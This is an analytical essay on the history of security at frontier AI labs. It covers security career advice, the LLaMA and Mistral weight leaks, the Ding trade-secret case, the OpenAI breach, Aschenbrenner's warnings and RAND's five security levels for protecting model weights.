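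In April 2023, 80,000 Hours went further and made information security one of its priority paths, the careers it ranks as likely to do the most good. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives several reasons. Many people at important employers, particularly AI labs, had often told the organization that security jobs were very important and hard to fill. It thought people looking for high-impact careers underrated the field, so each talented newcomer could add a lot. Many employers also wanted staff who cared about reducing catastrophic risks. And someone who trained but never found such a job would still have valuable skills.

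Labs were now reporting shortages directly, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser had reasoned mostly from one funder's failed search and their expectations about future attacks. Their reports are better evidence, although employers in most fields would like more applicants, and 80,000 Hours gave no figure for how many jobs were open.

80,000 Hours also cited an official projection that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35 percent between 2021 and 2031. The projected growth made the career safer for anyone who trained, but it also meant that the labs would have to compete with other employers for those analysts.

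The same few people helped with several of these texts, so the agreement between the texts shows that a small group was persistent, not that several independent investigations reached the same result. Ladish commented on the first post, co-wrote the second and contributed to the career review, while Muehlhauser commented on the second. Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Bloomfield was also helping him recruit people to the field in 2022.

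### Too many security specialists

The advice soon drew a complaint from a mentor in the same community, who had counseled effective altruists on security and IT careers for several years. People in IT used to ask the mentor whether they should become machine learning researchers. After AI theft drew new attention, they asked how to retrain as security specialists. The mentor argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of them should stay where they were.

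Part of the argument was that organizations working on AI risk need other technical skills too. They need people to build and maintain the cloud systems on which they run and test AI models. A good software engineer or IT manager can also make everyone else more productive. If all these people retrained for security, the organizations would be short of staff for this other work.

The mentor also thought that too many specialists could make security worse. Security depends on how engineers build a system and how administrators run it, and a specialist often can't repair a bad design afterwards. An organization with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff, because the security team might know what was wrong with the servers but be unable to rebuild them properly.

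The mentor was warning about balance, and still called security a great choice and pointed out that people often move between technical jobs anyway. The mentor gave no figures showing that the labs had more security applicants than they could use. The complaint is best read as evidence that the career advice had changed what people wanted to do.

Later research by the funder, Open Philanthropy, which had by then renamed itself Coefficient Giving, supports the point about infrastructure. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, based on a fairly quick look at the field, Abbey Chaver reported that mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, very large cloud companies or national security were among the scarcest people. She also found a shortage of engineers who knew the infrastructure behind AI models in depth, and of people who could write standards or persuade industry to adopt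 them, needs that a beginner with a new security certificate would not meet.

### Recruiting people who already knew security

The 2019 plan had assumed that concern about catastrophe was the hardest quality to find, and that people who had it could learn security. 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025 to helping the world through the arrival of AGI, and its later advice reversed this assumption. In June 2026, its *AI security* recommended the field mainly to people with professional security experience. 80,000 Hours thought they could learn what they needed to know about AI, much of it on the job. AI specialists would need time and practice to learn to think like attackers, and 80,000 Hours considered the problems too urgent to wait for that. One commenter in 2019 had made a similar suggestion.

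Experienced people had also become easier to attract. Open Philanthropy had struggled to compete with technology companies in 2018. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, even nonprofits and small companies in AI security could offer salaries comparable to those of other security jobs, and frontier labs paid a lot. Security experts no longer had to make a large financial sacrifice to work on catastrophic risks, so employers could worry less about whether candidates had cared about those risks for years.

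Training programs show some of the same change. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* described a four-week course in London in August 2025, designed for AI safety researchers and engineers, that taught basic security and attacks on AI models and the chips that run them. For the 2026 edition, *Applications open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* invited 10 to 12 security professionals with at least five years of hands-on experience and required no background in AI. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a four-month remote program with applications due in December 2025, was also for experienced professionals.

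AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is a free course of two to six weeks for people without a security background. Most mornings, students study a famous break-in, then spend the rest of the day building a defense that might have stopped it. The organizers describe the course as an entry point and also recommend it to people who want to judge others' security proposals.

Some security professionals remained hard to persuade. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* argues that many of them have heard too many exaggerated claims about AI products. Their employers also pay them to prevent ransomware and regulatory trouble, which leaves little time to think about global catastrophe. The author, who worked on AI at Australia's cyber intelligence agency in 2023, has a financial interest in the problem because they sell AI security courses, but the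 account fits what the commenter had noticed in 2019.

### Who actually changed jobs

The clearest link between the advice and a career move is one comment from 2019. A reader wrote that the post by Zabel and Muehlhauser had caused them to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer inside Google, and that they would start the following Tuesday. Someone later asked how the change had gone, but the discussion contains no answer. The move closely followed the post's advice, but there is no sign of whether it led to work on AI risk.

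Jason Clinton's career is a more prominent example, though it is harder to credit to the advice. In March 2023, while leading a security team at Google, he started a book club to help effective altruists move into security. He wrote in *EA Infosec* (2023) that he had used the same book to train general software engineers as security engineers on his team. The book took up the first five months of an 18-month program, so he warned that reading it would not be enough for a career change. Later that year he became Anthropic's security chief, according to IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton*. His move from Google to a lab matched the path described in the 2019 post, but he had already worked in security for 11 years when he started the book club.

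Ladish gave the most encouraging account in his February 2024 talk. In 2022 he and a colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's entire security team, and by the time of the talk the team had a few dozen people. About 100 people had come to an AI security event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and many more were approaching him and 80,000 Hours about the problem. He was in a good position to notice the change, though he had left Anthropic in 2022 and had helped to promote the field. The rapid progress of AI could also have increased interest by making the problem easier to see. A growing company hires more security staff anyway, so the growth of Anthropic's team does not show how many people joined because of career advice.

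A count of the people 80,000 Hours advised who then took security jobs at labs would have been better evidence, but the organization gave none when it announced the priority path in 2023 or in its 2026 guide. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, contains only a tentative remark that the field might need more people in AI security.

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against extreme risks, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. Between 30 and 40 had worked on protecting models and algorithms from theft. She made the estimate by listing organizations and guessing how many people at each had contributed, and she probably missed unpublished work. Without a similar count from 2019, her estimate can't show how fast the field grew, and it doesn't show how people entered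 it.

Spending on training is better documented than its results. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* reproduces the description of a $223,134 Open Philanthropy grant to Conjecture, an AI company, for a four-week course in securing advanced AI systems. The course was planned for 20 participants, or about $11,200 each. The grant description does not include the number who later worked in security.

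## Leaks, a break-in and a theft case, 2023–2024

In 2022, people who warned about theft from AI labs had to use examples from other companies, such as the Lapsus$ attack on the chip designer Nvidia. Over the next two years, four incidents involving AI developers became public. Recipients of two language models leaked the weights, a hacker read staff discussions at OpenAI, and a Google engineer copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers. As far as has been reported, nobody in these cases took the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one kept on its developer's own servers.

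### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers could download the files if Meta approved their application. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on a Friday in early March. Copies spread quickly through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server for Meta to shut down. One user asked Meta to add the link to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

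On standard tests, LLaMA matched or beat some much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model available to the public. Meta had sent the weights to other people's computers before the leak, so better protection of its own servers could not have prevented it. Sella Nevo's calculation about trustworthy employees applies even more strongly to a release like this. If Meta had approved 200 researchers (an invented figure), and each had a 98 percent chance of keeping the files private, the chance that all 200 would do so was less than 2 percent.

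Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, called the release part of a "race to the bottom" to spread models as widely as possible.

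On June 6, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's servers instead. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread. They were worried about spam, fraud and malware, and did not mention foreign spies.

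Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported. In July, Meta let the public download the weights of its next model, Llama 2, so the leak had not led the company to guard its weights more closely.

The second leaked model was built on Llama 2. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights of an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good and noticed that its prompt format resembled that of models from Mistral, a French AI company. The Decoder reported that it equaled or beat Mistral's best openly available model in most early tests, and that on one test only GPT-4 did better.

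Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model, in a compressed version that needs less computing power. Mensch called the model old. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, which can help trace a leak but can't stop one. According to VentureBeat, Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

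Both companies had given their weights to outsiders and relied on them not to pass the files on. A lab that only lets customers send requests to a model on its own servers doesn't take that risk, though a hacker or an employee could still copy the weights. The leaks are therefore good evidence of how quickly weights spread once they are out, but they are little help in judging how easily someone could steal them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

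### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, an announcement by the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, gives the prosecution's account of what he did next. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

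The material described Google's custom AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors did not list any model weights. A rival could use these designs to train its own models more cheaply, but only after spending a great deal on chips and engineers.

Ding copied text from Google's source files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection. The method works well for documents but could not be used to copy terabytes of model weights. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to guard designs and algorithmic insights, which an insider can carry out a page at a time.

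The public learned of the case in March 2024, when the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that a grand jury had charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

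To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. They pointed to his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote about improving China's computing infrastructure. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence of intent or knowledge was insufficient and threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the convictions for trade secret theft, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

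Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with MiraclePlus, a startup program that had invested in it, and three other Chinese companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according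 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Unless the Justice Department wins its appeal, the case shows that an employee with ordinary access and a crude method could take valuable designs from one of the world's largest technology companies, but not that a foreign intelligence service was behind him. A professional spy would probably have been harder to catch.

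### The break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or law enforcement. In July 2024 the New York Times revealed the break-in, citing two people familiar with it. The Star also ran the article, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

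According to the same two people, the executives kept quiet partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security. If they were right about the hacker, the incident is more worrying in one respect, because a state could presumably have done at least as much. The stolen discussions were also a source of algorithmic insights, which a lab can lose through its chat system even when its weights are safe.

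Because OpenAI did not disclose the break-in publicly, other labs could not learn from it for more than a year. By the time the story appeared, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, had joined its board. Neither step is clearly a response to the incident. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that it had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT", which came out in November 2022.

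### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Some OpenAI employees were more worried than the executives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account in the June 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, which Transformer summarizes in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he shared it with some board members. The board apparently "hassled leadership about security", the leaders were unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him an official warning.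 According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he also said the department had called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

The dates are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2025) describes Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI as a year, and he left in spring 2024, so he would have arrived around the time of the break-in or shortly after. That makes a memo written weeks before the break-in unlikely. Either the published dates are imprecise or he was describing a different incident, though the newspaper thought he was alluding to this one. If the memo came first, the incident gave him a reason to take an existing warning to the board.

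OpenAI and Aschenbrenner also disagree about why he lost his job. OpenAI accused him of leaking sensitive information in a document about safety and security he had shared with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already published a similar timetable. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

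OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, denied this, saying that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". She said the company appreciated them but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. His account is much more detailed but not necessarily more accurate, and no published document settles the question. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns while he worked there.

A lab worried about foreign spies also has to decide whom to hire and how to screen them. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. Knight said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came with some risks it still had to work out.

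### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, about two months after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that companies could build AGI by 2027. Fortune reported that it went viral. The security chapter made many of the same demands as Yudkowsky's 2017 memo, but in public and in much stronger language.

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods OpenAI used to build the model. He thought the theft of weights would be far more dangerous once an AI system could do AI research. A country that stole such a system could use it to improve its own AI and erase the original lab's lead. Both countries would then be racing, with no time left for safety work. Since labs would need years to prepare to protect weights from a state, he wanted them to begin at once.

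He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner, because the labs were already developing the methods they would later use to build AGI. He estimated that algorithmic advances made computing power about three times as effective each year, close to the rate implied by RAND's figure of a halving every eight months. Over four years the gain would be about a hundredfold, so a thief with all the secrets could do as much with one chip as someone without them could do with a hundred. American export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese labs, an effect that one year of leaked secrets could cancel.

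This comparison assumes that Chinese labs would not discover or read about the same methods anyway. That was a poor assumption in the 2010s, when researchers published most of what they found. Aschenbrenner argued that the assumption was becoming more reasonable, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances and academic researchers contributed little at the frontier.

He recommended starting with measures that private companies already used. Some trading firms, he wrote, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of any one advance, few enough to vet and monitor closely. Later the labs would need much more:

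- data centers with no outside network connection, guarded like military bases, including the ones that serve customers;
- security clearances for staff, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave for another job;
- work in rooms built for classified material, and approval from several people before anyone runs code;
- regular test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

Aschenbrenner believed that only a government could provide this level of protection. He was much more willing than Yudkowsky to involve the state.

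Some people objected that strict security would slow the labs down. Aschenbrenner accepted that a lab might lose to its competitors if it alone slowed by 10 percent. But if every American lab slowed equally, he argued, none would fall behind the others, and the country would keep most of its lead instead of losing it to theft. Others expected American labs to stay ahead even if their secrets leaked. He replied that a lead of one or two months would leave far less time for safety work than a lead of one or two years.

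Aschenbrenner's evidence about the labs was mostly anecdotal. He wrote that researchers discussed secrets at San Francisco parties and that people could see secrets through office windows. His main documented case was Ding's indictment, from which he reasoned that if someone could fool Google so easily, other labs were probably worse off. That inference is reasonable for theft by insiders. The judge's later ruling weakens his further claim that the case was part of a Chinese espionage campaign and "probably just the tip of the iceberg".

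The chapter's urgency also depends on Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, which Kannegieter (2024) disputed in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. Outsiders cannot easily check this prediction, because a successful spy leaves little public evidence.

### Did the incidents cause recognition?

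Many of the main warnings and commitments came before the incidents, so the incidents alone don't explain how people realized that lab security was a problem.

| Date | Incident | Warning or policy step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | | Zabel and Muehlhauser recommend security careers |
| May 2022 | Ding begins copying files, unknown to the public | Ladish and Heim call for an extraordinary effort to protect AGI projects |
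| January 2023 | | 80,000 Hours' full career review appears |
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's messaging systems, unknown to the public | |
| March 2023 | LLaMA leaks | |
| April 2023 | OpenAI tells its staff about the break-in | 80,000 Hours makes information security a priority path |
| July 2023 | | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promise the White House that they will protect unreleased model weights |
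| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first frontier safety policy |
| January 2024 | A Mistral model leaks | |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors announce the case against Ding | |
| May 2024 | | RAND publishes its full report on securing model weights |
| June 2024 | | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| July 2024 | The press reports the OpenAI break-in | |

The Mistral leak and the Ding case came too late to explain the promises of 2023. The OpenAI break-in could have influenced people inside the company that year, but not the public. Only LLaMA had leaked publicly before the first policy steps. 80,000 Hours announced its priority path a month after that leak, but it cited employers' difficulty in finding staff, and it had published its career review before the leak.

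A few documents cite an incident as a reason for acting. The senators wrote to Meta because of the LLaMA leak, but they asked for information about the model's release and did not propose security standards. The State Department cited the theft from Google to justify its sanctions, but the sanctions punish companies it believes took part or benefited, and require nothing of the labs. RAND's report on securing model weights also cites leaks, as examples in a much broader study of attacks.

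Companies rarely explain why they spend money on security, so incidents may have had unrecorded effects. But even after the two leaks and the Ding indictment, lab leaders talked mostly about future danger. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She said it might help a bad actor "down the road", but called that very speculative.

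Aschenbrenner's story about the OpenAI board is the best evidence that an incident changed anyone's priorities. He says the company's leaders had already read his memo, and most had called it helpful, but the board began pressing them about security only after the incident led him to share the memo more widely.

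## RAND's reports on securing model weights and research

By 2023 several people had argued that frontier labs needed much better security, but they had no common way of saying how much better. Yudkowsky's memo named no level of attacker between a little brother and major governments, and Ladish and Heim simply asked for an extraordinary effort. If a lab said it took security seriously, outsiders could not tell whether it meant it could stop a teenager or a foreign intelligence service. Researchers at RAND tried to give labs and governments a shared scale.

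### The interim report

RAND published an interim report in 2023 by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, they found 40 "meaningfully distinct" ways to attack a lab's model weights. Nevo told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the models of the time, but he thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter for national security within two years. He did not think the labs were on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would then want them.

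Others doubted that weights were worth guarding so closely. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because people already knew how to train models and could download the weights of existing ones. A Stanford policy brief found little evidence that openly available models added risk beyond that of closed models or older technology. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks.

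These objections apply to models whose abilities anyone can get elsewhere. Nevo meant future models that might have no free equivalent, so he and the critics could both have been right in 2023. His team later advised anyone choosing a model's level of protection to consider whether comparable abilities were already available by other means.

The full report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, came out in May 2024, after more than a year of work. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) settled on 38 methods of attack, or "attack vectors". They sorted attackers into five classes, estimated which methods each class could carry out, and described five corresponding levels of protection.

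### Interviews and scoring

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts:

- 6 government national security staff who specialized in information security
- 6 prominent information security experts from industry
- 8 senior security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs
- 2 specialists in insider threats

The team collected methods of attack from the interviews and from academic papers, government documents, company reports and news stories. They kept a method if they found a real case in which it had worked, if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Readers cannot check those cases, but the team relied on them for only a few advanced methods used by states.

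The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The team turned these estimates into tentative scores, which it showed to the experts and then revised. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND classifies operations rather than the organizations that run them. An operation belongs to a class if its resources are roughly at or below that class's limits in the table and above the limits of the class before it. Each security level is defined by what a system at that level can do against operations in the matching class.

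| Operational capacity | Resources of the operation | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. No existing infrastructure or access to the organization. | **SL1:** can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000. Personal hacking infrastructure but no existing access. | **SL2:** can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks. |
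| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Major attack infrastructure but no existing access. The class also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but significant access. | **SL3:** can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human spying, physical operations and similar work, a year and up to $10 million. Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. | **SL4:** can likely stop most standard operations by these institutions. |
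| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion. State resources, with infrastructure and access developed over decades. | **SL5:** could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by these institutions. |

The same intelligence service can run operations in either of the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, depending on how much it wants the target. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces.

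OC3 groups together attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a Russian ransomware gang. Nevo explained that both can probably get past a lab's first line of defense. The researcher is already inside, and the gang may know of a software flaw that its makers have not yet discovered. Many of the same measures work against both, and the cost of stopping each is similar. A lab that can stop the gang but not the researcher has not reached SL3.

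The words "likely" and "most" also leave room for a good deal of theft. If an SL4 system stops 80 percent of OC4 operations, to use an invented figure, and foreign states launch five independent operations against it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Any lab that many states target therefore needs to stop a much larger share of operations than "most" requires.

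### The methods of attack

Nevo and colleagues divide the 38 methods into nine categories:

- exploiting software flaws to run unauthorized code (4 methods)
- misusing passwords and other credentials that belong to real users (4)
- breaking the system that controls access (4)
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights (3)
- attacking through the AI model or the software behind it (5)
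- reaching protected data or networks by indirect means, such as eavesdropping (3)
- gaining physical access to buildings or machines, up to and including a military takeover (7)
- compromising a supplier of software, equipment or services (3)
- bribing, threatening or otherwise using people (5)

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. Each can be a separate route to the weights, so excellent protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against bribery. Nevo therefore told Rodriguez and Harris that he could not really name the most important method, since a lab should worry most about the one it defends against least.

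### How to read a score

In its feasibility table, RAND estimates how likely five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5, are to succeed at "candidate placement", which means getting a spy hired by the target. It gives OC1 to OC3, which include criminal gangs, a chance of up to 20 percent. It gives a standard state operation (OC4) a 40 to 60 percent chance and a top-priority state operation (OC5) a chance of more than 80 percent.

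The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when more steps remain. The estimate also accounts for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. The 5 for candidate placement therefore means that a state making its greatest effort would probably get a useful spy into an ordinary technology company, not that it has an 80 percent chance of stealing Anthropic's weights.

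Nevo and colleagues first used the scores to assign each defense against a particular method to the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. Measures against planted employees therefore start at SL4. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so measures against it start at SL3. The team then adjusted the lists in further discussions with the experts.

The table also shows how much the danger increases when states are the attackers. Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 methods and never score above 3, while top-priority state operations score 5 on 20 of them. Nine methods, including armed break-ins and pressure through people or organizations with influence over the lab, score 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for states. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defense against these. The text of RAND's report gives the number of such methods as eight in one place and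 "about a dozen" in another, so the boundary between state and non-state methods is evidently approximate.

### What each level adds

RAND set a benchmark for each level, listing the measures RAND considers the minimum needed to reach it. Each benchmark includes all the measures for the levels below.

SL1 consists mostly of measures any company can buy or switch on, such as multifactor authentication, regular software updates and space in a cloud provider's data center. RAND advises organizations at this stage to use standard products, because measures they design themselves are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

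At SL2, a lab applies good industry practice everywhere. It stores weights only on servers, keeps track of every copy, and rewards outsiders who report flaws. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

At SL3, a lab assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who still need them work through software that makes copying difficult. The lab also runs a program to detect insider threats, pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

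SL4 requires bigger sacrifices in convenience and productivity. At the most sensitive points, the lab stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware, and uses special hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them all, which gives the security team time to notice. The lab also adopts confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip is processing it. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and the authority to refuse compromises. The lab also vets its investors.

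At SL5, the lab keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. The network's protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret material in special compartments. If an important system breaks, staff may have to leave it broken because they cannot connect an outside device to repair it.

The benchmarks also require more independent layers of security at each level: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 4 percent, through four 0.16 percent, and through eight about 1 in 390,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. A bribed administrator who manages several layers might defeat all of those at once.

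Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, including storing the weights centrally, giving fewer people access to them, and having outsiders carry out realistic test attacks. They thought a lab could complete most of these within about a year if it made them a priority, and wrote that the frontier labs had not yet fully carried them out.

SL5 was not possible in 2024. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, such as a secure device that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. The team thought that developing and installing the critical measures against the strongest attackers might take about five years. They were unsure whether anyone would do the work without being asked, and they expected a lab to need help from the national security community to reach SL5 in full. On that estimate, a lab that began in 2024 would have finished around 2029, while Aschenbrenner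 thought companies could build AGI by 2027. The lab would also have had to accept the dependence on government that Yudkowsky feared in 2017.

### Limits of the evidence

The scores look more precise than they are. Some experts gave ranges or general comments instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues call each score a rough "center of mass" of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An undisputed score may therefore reflect either agreement or a lack of close review. The table does not show how many experts contributed to each score or how much they disagreed.

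The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about states, spying and physical attacks, which matter most for SL4 and SL5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks every year from the weaker classes of attacker and know what to expect from them, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the strongest.

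The scores could be too high or too low. The team threw out an expert's estimate when known cases contradicted it. This rule tends to raise scores, because a known break-in can show that an attack is feasible, but hardly any evidence can show that an attack is impossible. But many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would make states look weaker than they are.

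The experts also argued about particular defenses. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The most controversial measures at the higher security levels were those that would most harm a lab's productivity and culture.

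Each security level has a definition, which says which attackers a system can stop, and a benchmark, which lists what the lab should install. RAND relied on expert judgment to link the two. It did not build an SL3 system and attack it with the resources of a criminal syndicate, and it did not assign a level to any lab. A lab could complete every item on the SL3 list and still have a gap that a criminal syndicate could find, or it could protect itself equally well by other means. RAND offered the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard, although some labs later referred to the levels in their safety policies. RAND also studied how regulators enforce security standards in other high-risk industries.

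Advances in AI since 2024 have probably also made the classes harder to apply. RAND defined them by people, time and money, and one hacker with a strong AI model may now be able to do work that once took a team.

### Can any lab keep out a determined state?

Some of the experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and there is plenty of historical evidence for their view. Nevo and colleagues cite breaches at US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Frontier labs are younger, have less experience with foreign spies, and have to connect their models to the internet to sell them.

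RAND accepts much of this objection, which was right about the labs as they existed in 2024. Its researchers wrote that standard products and practices cannot protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They define even SL5 only as a level at which a lab could "plausibly" claim to stop most of such a state's operations.

The remaining disagreement is about purpose-built systems. Nevo had answered the pessimists by pointing to secrets that states wanted and failed to get. He also told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders can prevent any specific attack, and that the difficulty is the number of different attacks they must consider. A lab can reduce that number by removing connections, software and people. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies this approach to a data center that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly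 separate parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they could not freely change. But it is only a design, and doesn't show that a working data center would survive a real OC5 operation.

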